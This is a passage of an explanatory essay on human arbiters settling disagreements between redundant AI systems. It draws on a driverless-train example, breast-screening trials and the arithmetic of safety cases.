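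A strong enough warning can reduce over-reliance on a computer aid. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild statement about the aid's drawbacks had no effect, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, and did so again when the targets were rarer.

The train's supervisor sees a version fail in every dispute, but she may rarely see a real obstacle. If only 1 dispute in 200 involves an obstacle, she will safely release the brakes 199 times for every time she needs to keep them on, so she could come to expect a clear track.

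The evidence on short deadlines is weak. *Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had 5 to 10 seconds to recognise objects in road scenes. People working alone made errors in 20% of cases with 5 seconds, 15% with 6 or 8 seconds, and 38% with 10 seconds. Extra time is unlikely to have caused the increase at 10 seconds, so something else may have differed between the conditions.

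The experiment also compared two ways of working with an AI. The final answers were wrong in 20% of cases when the AI marked objects first and a person corrected its marks, and in 32% when the person answered first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider. Söffker and Shyshova give an error rate of 11% for the AI alone, but they calculated this from a general accuracy score for the detector. Their counts of people's corrections imply that the AI was wrong on at least 23% of the cases it marked first, so the corrections probably improved on the AI's answers.

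Arbiters also need practice at the whole task, which they may seldom do if they handle only disputes. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) warn that people who rely on AI advice may lose skill. One study they cite, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. In procedures without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

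### Whether a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

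Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.23$, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options ($g = -0.27$). For creative tasks, $g$ was 0.19, which is not clearly different from zero.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Campagner and colleagues' medical datasets,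 described earlier, followed the same pattern.

Later work has mostly supported the average result, though it may not hold over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the same team found a loss again in newer studies of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone ($g = 0.53$) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* is not an independent replication, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

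The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show a clear effect. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect from explanations, while the newer one linked them to larger improvements over people working alone.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. An arbiter, by contrast, sees only disputed cases. She could perform better than the versions on those cases even if the versions perform better overall, and the 2024 results would then favour including her.

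Barot (2024) explains in *Human supervision, hybrid decisions* that European data protection law often requires human involvement in automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and warns that this involvement can make the results worse.

### What the arbiter sees, and when

The designer first decides whether the arbiter should answer before seeing the versions' outputs. A study by Berger and colleagues supports having the arbiter answer first. Using 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, the study compared people who received AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI without seeing the AI's answer. The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall.

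| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Independent second person was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| The AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, so they resisted bad advice but also ignored good advice. On these figures, the independent second person does better if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements, and in the datasets it was right in about 62%. As in their earlier study, Berger and colleagues simulated the tree, so no second person knew that a case was disputed.

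The main drawback of answering first is that it takes longer. In the road-scene experiment, people also made more errors when they answered first, although the AI's prompts to reconsider may have caused many of them. On the train, the brakes are already on, so looking carefully usually only adds delay.

Telling the arbiter to examine a case before seeing the systems' outputs may not be enough. Readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to examine the images before looking at the aid's output, but they did not have to record an opinion first. A stronger design would hide the outputs until the arbiter has entered an answer and her confidence in it, and would store any later change separately.

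The next choice is whether to show the arbiter the vote count. Suppose the majority is right on 80% of disputed cases and she is right on 90%, with independent errors. When she and the majority agree, they are right about 97% of the time. When they differ, she is right about 69% of the time, so she should keep her answer. The count should change her mind only when she is unsure. For example, if she is only 60% confident and the majority disagrees with her, the majority is more likely to be right.

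Showing the arbiter the count from the start risks the kind of pressure that Tsuchiya and Baba observed, while hiding it deprives her of useful evidence when she is unsure. Revealing it after she has answered keeps most of the benefit of both approaches, though she may still give in to a wrong majority. The designer can reduce this risk by letting her keep the train stopped on her own authority but requiring further evidence before she releases it.

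Explaining the disagreement could help the arbiter find what to check. If one version outputs "blocked", the screen could outline the dark shape that version detected and show an enlarged view from a second camera. But explanations can persuade people to accept mistakes. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, written explanations improved accuracy but made people follow both right and wrong advice more. Berger and colleagues found that expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain AI advice.

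Mishra and colleagues recommend explaining the conflict and what it means for the system's reliability, instead of arguing each side separately. Another approach is to list evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a tool that does this in an electricity control room, but gives no figures for its effect on operators' errors. For a supervisor with little time, an image she can check is probably more useful than several paragraphs of reasoning.

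### Keeping the arbiter alert and in practice

Operators can insert test cases with known answers among the real disputes. The supervisor then encounters obstacles more often, and the operator can estimate the supervisor's error rate directly. The test cases should include some in which the majority is wrong, because otherwise a supervisor could score well by following the majority.

The estimate needs many cases to be useful. If she makes 10 errors in 100 tests, her true error rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. Tests also take time from real cases, and she may learn to recognise them. Even if she doesn't, her results may not match her everyday work. Alberdi and colleagues cite a study that found only a low correlation between readers' accuracy in tests and in the clinic, and suspect that readers adjust to the number of cancers they expect. The operator should therefore use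 a modest number of tests, send them only when no real case is waiting, and make sure her answer to a test can never move a train.

Rotating staff can limit fatigue by keeping each spell of arbitration short, and regular work without the AI lets them practise the whole task. A supervisor might spend part of each week controlling trains directly or examining full video recordings instead of isolated disputes. However, the operator must train more people, each of whom gets less experience of disputes, and a handover can lose information such as the location of a maintenance crew. Changing supervisors only between cases and giving the incoming supervisor a written list of open cases would reduce that risk.

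The arbiter role should rotate only among skilled people. When Berger and colleagues paired less skilled people with a highly skilled second person, the tree beat AI advice by 17 percentage points, but it did about 1 point worse than AI advice when the second person was also less skilled. Since only disputed cases reach the second person, an operator can reserve the role for its best staff, as long as they also get enough routine work to stay in practice.

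### If the arbiter does not answer in time

Every escalated case needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if it passes. For the train, the rule might be that the brakes stay on, the case goes to a second supervisor after 60 seconds, and the log records "no answer". Recording silence as approval would hide how often people fail to respond.

A fixed default removes the pressure to guess, and engineers can test it in advance. But an arbiter may let difficult cases expire if the default spares her a decision, and the default can create new problems, such as a train stopped in a tunnel. The operator should therefore count expired cases as a sign of poor staffing or poor design. Where the system cannot safely stop, its fallback controller must keep it safe for as long as the arbiter might need.

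The deadline should allow for slow responses, and an earlier alert can give the supervisor more time. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposal for power grids in which the AI warns operators in advance when it has low confidence in its action. A train could similarly alert the supervisor and slow down when one version's confidence begins to fall, before the versions disagree. The supervisor would then receive more alerts, many of them about disagreements that never happen.

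### When disputes arrive in bursts

Disputes can arrive together because many trains meet the same conditions. Low sun might produce reflections that one version classifies as obstacles on every train heading west. Suppose that one supervisor can review $c$ cases an hour, that $a$ normally arrive, and that a burst brings $b$ an hour for $T$ hours. If there is no queue when the burst begins and $b$ is greater than $c$, the number waiting when it ends is

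$$Q = (b-c)T$$

If a burst leaves $Q$ cases waiting, the queue takes $Q/(c-a)$ hours to clear, where $c$ is the number of cases the arbiter can review per hour and $a$ is the number that normally arrive per hour. If each review takes two minutes, $c$ is 30. Suppose 10 cases normally arrive each hour and a burst brings 60 in one hour. At the end of that hour, 30 cases are waiting. A case that arrives then waits an hour, and the queue clears an hour and a half after the burst ends.

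The supervisor could keep up by spending one minute on each case, but she would probably make more mistakes. In the earlier example of 100,000 demands, escalation is no better than a majority vote once she gets 20% of disputes wrong. If hurrying raises her error rate from 10% to 25%, the operator would do better to leave the trains stopped than to let her rush.

An attacker can deliberately cause a burst of escalations. If any disagreement triggers escalation, the attacker needs to mislead only one version, which is easier than causing a silent failure by misleading all three. Harmless patterned boards beside the track might be enough. The attacker might want to halt traffic, to keep the supervisor busy while an alert about a real obstacle waits in the queue, or to make her so used to false alarms that she dismisses the next alarm.

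With a safe default, a long queue causes delays instead of collisions. If trains stay stopped until the arbiter answers, the real obstacle can be behind 30 reflections in the queue without a train hitting it. If trains proceed after 60 seconds without an answer, the same burst removes the human check just when the versions are least reliable.

The default does not protect against the disruption, so the operator also needs a plan for handling bursts of disputes. Software can group disputes from the same place so the supervisor can inspect that stretch of track once instead of reviewing every frame. She still has to check that each case in a group has the same cause, or a real obstacle could be hidden among the reflections. A second supervisor can be on call in case the queue passes a set length.

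The operator can also reduce the number of new cases. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that an airspace's capacity is limited mainly by how many aircraft its controllers can monitor. A railway could apply the same principle by holding trains at stations, or running them slowly enough to stop within the distance a simple sensor can check, until the queue shortens.

The voter's threshold for escalation should not rise automatically as the supervisor's queue grows. If it did, an attacker could flood the supervisor with harmless disputes and then get a dangerous case past the voter without review.

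## What trials in breast cancer screening show

Many European screening programmes already have two people read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides whether to recall the woman. When AI replaces one of the two readers, it judges the image independently, and humans still resolve any disagreement. Researchers have tried this on tens of thousands of patients.

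In the terms used so far, a woman with cancer is a demand, and if both readers judge her images normal, the result is a silent failure. Some of these cancers are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening round. Counting interval cancers shows how often the readers and arbiters failed together, but it takes two or three years.

*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* estimates what a second human reader adds. With a second reader, average sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, and the share of women referred for tests rose from 1.24% to 1.36%. The first reader had flagged one of the cancers later diagnosed between screenings, but it was dismissed at the consensus reading.

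Some centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both readers want to recall the woman. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* notes that European guidelines suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration but do not specify whether the two readings should be independent.

### Four roles for the AI

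| Role | What happens | Two independent judgements? |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | One person and the AI read separately, and people arbitrate | Yes, one human and one machine |
| Additional reader | Two people read as usual, and people review cases that only the AI flags | Yes, two human and one machine |
| Sorting cases | The AI's risk score determines whether one or two people read the case | Not if the readers see the AI's output |
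| Clearing low-risk cases | Nobody reads cases that the AI scores as low risk | No, one machine judgement |

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, which tested an AI as a second reader and as an additional reader. Two radiologists and the AI read each case without seeing each other's answers. If any of them flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and could see all the AI's results.

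GEMINI, a Scottish study, used AI as an additional reader. The human readers saw the AI's output only after they had finished routine double reading, and only if the AI recommended a recall and they had not (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI scored each case from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two readers, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University explains, so even two readers of the same case did not judge independently of the AI. If the AI gives a cancer a low score, the case loses its second reader and the remaining reader may have no mark to follow, so a single AI error can weaken both checks.

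The German study PRAIM is harder to classify. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tags the least suspicious cases "normal" before anyone reads them. For the most suspicious cases, the radiologist answers first, and if she sees nothing wrong, a "safety net" alert shows her where to look again. Two people still read every case, but both may see the same tag if they use the software.

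The PRAIM team only simulated clearing low-risk cases without a human reader. A Dutch team studied a related strategy in which the AI decides the cases it is certain about and radiologists read the rest. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. Radiologists also made more mistakes on the cases the AI was uncertain about, so the strategy gives them cases that they also find hard.

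### Results from live screening

| Study | Design | Women | Cancers found per 1,000, without and with AI | Women recalled, without and with AI | Human reading with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Randomised | 105,934 | 5.0 and 6.4 | 2.0% and 2.2% (first 80,033 women) | 44% less |
| ScreenTrustCAD (AI as second reader) | Same women under each arrangement | 55,581 | 4.5 and 4.7 | 2.9% and 2.8% | Half the initial readings, 21% more consensus discussions |
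| PRAIM | Observational | 461,818 | 5.7 and 6.7 (adjusted) | 3.8% and 3.7% (adjusted) | Two readers as before |
| GEMINI (AI as additional reader) | Same women before and after the extra review | 10,889 | 9.7 and 10.7 | 4.5% and 5.0% | 6% more |

MASAI provides the only randomised evidence in the table. The news site AuntMinnie described it in early 2026 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the difference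 could be due to chance.

In MASAI, AI-supported screening raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is only indirect evidence of fewer missed cancers. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, so it also rises when screening finds cancers that would not have appeared before the next round. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have reached about 78%.

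The next screening round might have found the additional cancers anyway, or they might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that detecting them was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. MASAI tested sorting and marking together, so its results cannot separate their effects. They are stronger evidence for AI-assisted reading in general than for an independent machine judgement under arbitration.

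ScreenTrustCAD tests that arrangement more directly. Two radiologists and an AI all judged the same women, so Dembrower and colleagues could compare several combinations of readers. Two radiologists found 250 cancers and recalled 1,629 women, while one radiologist and the AI found 261 and recalled 1,556. The AI as the only initial reader found 246 and recalled 861, though two radiologists still discussed every case it flagged. All three readers together found 269 cancers, so the AI missed 23 that a radiologist flagged, and both radiologists missed 19 that the AI flagged.

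However, the consensus readers knew what all three initial readers had concluded. In a real service with one radiologist and the AI, they would not have a second radiologist's opinion and might decide differently.

Results also depend on which reader the AI replaces. In a Danish simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers were more experienced and performed better than first readers. Replacing the second reader would therefore remove the stronger of the two human judgements.

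PRAIM is by far the largest study, but its radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI. They used it more often for cases tagged "normal", and Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and the correction more than doubled that difference. A check for remaining bias found almost none, but its margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way. About 0.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

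GEMINI measured the benefit of having people look again at cases they had not recalled. The AI flagged 1,345 of these cases. Arbiters recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Arbiters had already dismissed four of the 11 before the AI's output was available.

De Vries and colleagues also simulated ways to reduce the workload. In one, a second person reads a case only if the first person and the AI disagree, much as in the hybrid confirmation tree. This reduced the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening had found. In another, the second person reads every case unless the first person and the AI both advise against a recall. This reduced the workload by 37% and missed no cancers that routine screening had found. These results depend on the assumption that people would read the same way under the new arrangement.

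The results for clearing cases without a human reader also come from simulation. If nobody had read the 56.7% of cases that PRAIM's software tagged "normal", the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. Readers found 20 cancers among the 154,891 "normal" cases in the AI group, or about 1 in 7,700. The true number could be higher, because this count leaves out any cancers that the AI and both readers missed.

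The makers of the AI were involved in the three non-randomised studies through funding or staff. MASAI's listed funders were public bodies and a cancer charity.

### What arbiters do with the AI's flags

A person and an AI disagree more often than two people do. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two London centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, replacing the second reader with AI raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4%. In a larger simulation, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

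Warren and colleagues estimate that replacing a reader still cut total reading time by 40% across the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But the people who arbitrate may not be the ones whose time the AI saves, so a service could have too few arbiters even as its total workload falls.

Arbiters in ScreenTrustCAD recalled women at different rates depending on who had flagged them. The counts below come from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, which covers slightly fewer women than the main results. The last column is calculated from those counts.

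| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 14.2% | 9 | 0.5 |
| AI | 1,886 | 4.6% | 19 | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 57.2% | 9 | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 38.6% | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 82.6% | 137 | 28.3 |

Cases flagged by both a radiologist and the AI led to a cancer diagnosis about seven times as often as cases flagged by two radiologists. One would hope for this when combining different kinds of decision makers, because their false alarms tend to fall on different women. Yet arbiters recalled a smaller share of the cases flagged by a radiologist and the AI than of those flagged by two radiologists.

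The arbiters seem to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman on the AI's flag than on a radiologist's. Of the women they recalled on the AI's flag alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those they recalled on one radiologist's flag. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the arbiters were more likely to dismiss the AI's flag because they knew two radiologists had seen nothing suspicious. The difference in cancer rates does not prove that the arbiters should have recalled more women on the AI's flag, because the cases they dismissed may have looked much less suspicious than those they recalled. Follow-up in ScreenTrustCAD was not yet long enough to count the cancers among the dismissed cases.

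Warren and colleagues used mammograms from 45,602 women with 39 months of follow-up, and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs as they would at work. The study was retrospective, so the decisions affected no patients. The table compares the screening results for the 723 women with cancer when the first reader was paired with another person and when the first reader was paired with the AI. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

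| When the cancer was found | Initial readers | Neither flagged it | Flagged, then dismissed | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | Two people | 0 | 26 | 326 |
| | Person and AI | 3 | 24 | 325 |
| Between rounds (136) | Two people | 115 | 13 | 8 |
| | Person and AI | 92 | 32 | 12 |
| At the next round (235) | Two people | 205 | 17 | 13 |
| | Person and AI | 155 | 61 | 19 |

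The zero in the first row follows from the design, since a cancer could count as found at the original screening only if one of the original readers had flagged it. Among cancers found later, the AI reduced silent failures from 320 to 247, but recalls rose only from 21 to 31 because arbiters dismissed most of the additional flags. Before arbitration, the person and the AI together had flagged 65.4% of all the cancers, compared with 55.7% for the two people. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%.

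Even better arbiters would have made some of these dismissals. Across the whole study, arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of them, and in 36 of these the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who checked the mark and found healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss it. Some of the cancers found three years later may also have been too small to see. So part of the AI's apparent advantage before arbitration came from flagging women who had or later developed cancer, but marking the wrong place.

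In 44 of the other 48 cases, the AI had located the cancer correctly, though in 20 of these it had also marked other places. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse. Arbiters may have dismissed some cancers because the images had not changed since the previous mammogram. De Vries and colleagues found that this was the most common reason for dismissal in GEMINI, at 53.6%. Comparing images lets arbiters reject many false alarms, but a slow-growing cancer may not look very different after three years.

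Arbitration also prevented many unnecessary recalls. Based on the published rates, arbiters in the AI arm spared about 33 women without cancer a recall for each woman with cancer they dismissed, compared with about 42 in the human arm. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how a programme weighs a delayed diagnosis against the worry and cost of further tests.

Simulated arbitration can predict much larger gains than studies with real arbiters find. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's AI that Warren and colleagues evaluated, and predicted that 17.7% more cancers would be detected. When Warren and colleagues used real arbiters, the detection rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The two studies used different women, so the arbiters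 may not explain the whole gap, but a forecast is likely to be too high if it assumes that arbiters treat an AI's flag like a colleague's.

Raising the AI's threshold might make its flags more persuasive. PRAIM's safety net covered only the 1.5% of cases that the AI rated most suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 48% of them, and found 204 cancers as a result, or 9 for every 100 alerts. In ScreenTrustCAD, flags raised by the AI alone led to 1 cancer per 100 flags. The comparison is rough, because in PRAIM the other radiologist may already have flagged the same case. A higher threshold would also make the AI miss some of the subtle cancers that make an additional reader valuable.

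Warren and colleagues suggest showing arbiters the AI's confidence in each mark, training the AI on earlier mammograms, and giving readers feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. They also mention inviting some women back sooner than usual, which would give arbiters a middle option between recalling a woman and dismissing her for up to three years. Older research cited in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer* offers some support for this. Women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed went on to have more interval cancers than women whom both readers had cleared.

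### Using more than one AI product

None of the trials described here combined several AI products. The ScreenTrustCAD team compared three and used the best one. The "multi-vendor" simulation covers X-ray machines from several makers but only one AI product. MedImaging reports that EDITH, a British trial across 30 sites, will compare different AI tools, but does not mention combining them.

*Performance across different versions* lists results for several systems on Norwegian data. Given one woman with cancer and one without, each system would give the woman with cancer the higher score about 92% or 93% of the time. As with the train's versions, we can't tell from their similar accuracy whether the screening systems miss the same cancers.

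Updating a product may not help with the hardest cases. The newer of two versions in that study gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older version, but the share for interval cancers was almost unchanged, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

Researchers could use ScreenTrustCAD's design to test a combination of AI products by having several read the same mammograms and recording which women each one flagged. If either of two products could send a case to arbitration, the system would catch more cancers but give arbiters even more false alarms. If the products' false alarms fell on different women, requiring both to agree before overruling two human readers would give arbiters fewer flags, which they might take more seriously.

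### Limits for other systems

Mammogram readers work quickly, but they have no hard deadline. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a case tagged "normal" and 99 seconds for one with an alert. In GEMINI, 63% of the extra reviews took no more than 30 seconds. If a case is difficult, however, the arbiters can compare older images and talk to each other, and the woman's risk hardly changes while they do. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a supervisor who has to answer while a train is moving.

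Screening also has no safe default equivalent to stopping a train. Recalling every disputed case would be feasible, but it would subject thousands of healthy women to further tests. Screening can manage without such a default only because the arbiters always have time to decide.

Screening programmes eventually learn whether many of their decisions were correct, from biopsies within weeks and from interval cancers over the following years. Warren and colleagues needed that record to discover that arbiters were dismissing real cancers. An operator who never learns the outcomes of dismissed cases would see only that the arbiters had rejected many alarms.

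The reading task is also unusually settled. Each case normally consists of four standard views, and readers have agreed for decades on what to look for. Even so, the AI could not read 8.7% of cases in the London study and about 10% in GEMINI, for reasons such as implants or a non-standard number of images. Its performance can also change with the equipment. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's AI came from Siemens machines, and on the 35 cancers imaged with them, the AI arm's sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower than the human arm's, though the sample is too small to prove much. When engineers installed the same AI at 12 sites, they found that the data had shifted enough to require new thresholds. Images from a camera on a train will vary much more, because it has to work in snow, glare and darkness.

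## Arguing that the system is safe and keeping it so

A breast screening programme can introduce an AI and learn over the next three years which cancers it missed, but a railway can't wait for collisions to learn what a driverless train's obstacle detector misses. Its engineers have to argue that the detector is safe before the train carries passengers, and they do this in an *assurance case*, or safety case. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a top claim that rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence or by further claims.

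### The claims behind a failure rate

The train's system can fail on a demand because all the versions miss the obstacle (probability $s$), because the voter or something it relies on fails (probability $v$), or because the versions disagree and the arbiter decides wrongly. If $d$ is the share of demands that are disputed and $h$ is the arbiter's error rate on them, the whole system fails with probability at most

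$$s + v + dh$$

The table gives a limit for each part. The limits are invented, but the evidence is what a real argument would need.

| Claim | Limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each version rarely fails | 1% of demands | Tests on demands the developers never saw, with separate results for fog, snow and other hard conditions |
| All the versions rarely fail together | 1 in 10,000 demands | Every version's output on the same demands, compared with answers that people established without using the versions |
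| No single fault in the voter or its inputs defeats the system | 1 in 100,000 demands | Formal verification of the voter's code, and tests in which engineers cut, delay and corrupt each input |
| The arbiter performs as assumed | Wrong on 2% of disputed demands | Her decisions on real disputes and inserted test cases, at her normal working pace |

The limit on each version's failure rate also limits how many demands are disputed. A demand is disputed only if at least one version is wrong, so three versions that each fail on 1% of demands can disagree on at most 3%. At that maximum, the total is 0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.00071, or about 1 in 1,400 demands.

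The arbiter's errors account for about 85% of that total. Halving her error rate would reduce it by 42%, while halving the rate of silent failures would reduce it by only 7%. To bring her contribution down to 1 in 10,000, she could be wrong on no more than 1 disputed demand in 300, which would be difficult on cases hard enough that three machines disagree.

### How the claims go wrong

The railway needs each version's failure rate on demands, that is, when there is an obstacle to detect. A supplier can instead support its claim about each version with the percentage of all frames it gets right, which is the wrong measure. If 1 frame in 1,000 shows an obstacle, a version that always outputs "clear" is right on 99.9% of frames but fails on every demand.

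Errors in the test labels can undermine the claim about joint failures. Bloomfield and Rushby note that learned models need so much training data that developers often have another AI system label it. If developers label the test data in the same way, and the labelling model makes the same mistake as the versions, a silent failure is counted as a correct answer.

The step that combines outputs can also produce a bad result from good inputs. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But its classification of her kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", partly because the software that merged the sensor data gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. The car never determined which way she was moving.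 Tests of a voter should therefore include sequences in which the versions change their outputs from frame to frame.

An arbiter can have the right information and still decide wrongly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 1989 Kegworth air crash, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737 and smoke entered the cabin. On the earlier models the pilots knew, cabin air came from the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. Several instruments showed that the fault was in the left engine, but the pilots kept to their first explanation, and 47 people died. Tests of the train's supervisor should include cases in which the obvious explanation is wrong, such as a real branch among dozens of false alarms from low sun.

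### How many tests the silent-failure claim needs

Suppose the versions fail silently with probability $p$ on each demand. The chance of seeing no silent failures in $n$ independent demands is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, engineers need enough failure-free demands to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

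For a rate of 1 in 10,000, $n$ is 29,956, or about 30,000 demands. A single silent failure during the test raises the number to about 47,000. The same factor of three appears in Veríssimo's slides on self-driving cars, where supporting a claim of one death per 200 million miles takes at least 600 million miles without a death.

A test of this size would reveal the silent failures of the three versions in the earlier worked example. At a rate of 1 in 2,500 demands, there would be about 12.

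The calculation is valid only if the demands represent those in service. Bloomfield and Rushby list the conditions: testers must choose cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the check on each answer must be correct. The demands must also be separate events. A camera that takes 10 frames a second records 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but if they all show the same branch, they count as one demand.

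Real obstacles are too rare to supply enough cases. If each of 100 trains meets one a month, the fleet will take 25 years to meet 30,000. Engineers will have to stage or simulate most of them, and the claim then depends on how closely the simulation matches the line and whether it leaves out hazards nobody thought of.

Aviation has the same difficulty on a larger scale. The most serious failures of an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers need far less testing because they examine the design closely enough to be confident that it contains few faults or none. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, *conservative Bayesian inference* lets them expect about ten times as many further failure-free hours as they have already observed.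 Without that confidence, they have only an even chance of seeing the system run without failure for as long again as it already has.

The train's versions can't benefit from this, because engineers already know that each has faults. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it infeasible to understand a learned model as well as this would require. The voter is a short conventional program that engineers can examine line by line, so a limit of 1 in 100,000 is much more realistic for it than for the versions.

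### Why nobody should multiply the failure rates

If the versions failed independently, multiplying their failure rates could avoid most of this testing. A test of 300 demands without a failure is enough to claim that one version fails on less than 1% of demands. Three such versions would then fail together on fewer than 1 demand in a million.

The difficulty models described earlier explain why separately built versions usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Showing by testing that these particular versions are an exception would take about 3 million demands. Thirty thousand failure-free demands would be consistent with a rate of 1 in a million, but also with a rate almost 100 times higher. Demonstrating independence is therefore as hard as demonstrating the low failure rate that independence was supposed to prove.

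Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of two systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 and conclude that both will fail together on only 1 in 100 million. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and new ones keep turning up. In one San Francisco accident, which few test sets would have included, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian beneath a self-driving taxi, and the taxi dragged the person several yards.

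They do accept that tests can support modest confidence in independence and can reveal signs that it is missing. Engineers can also use a limit that requires no assumptions. The three versions cannot all fail together more often than any two of them do, so the lowest joint failure rate among the pairs is an upper limit on the rate at which all three fail together.

### Diversity as one layer of defence

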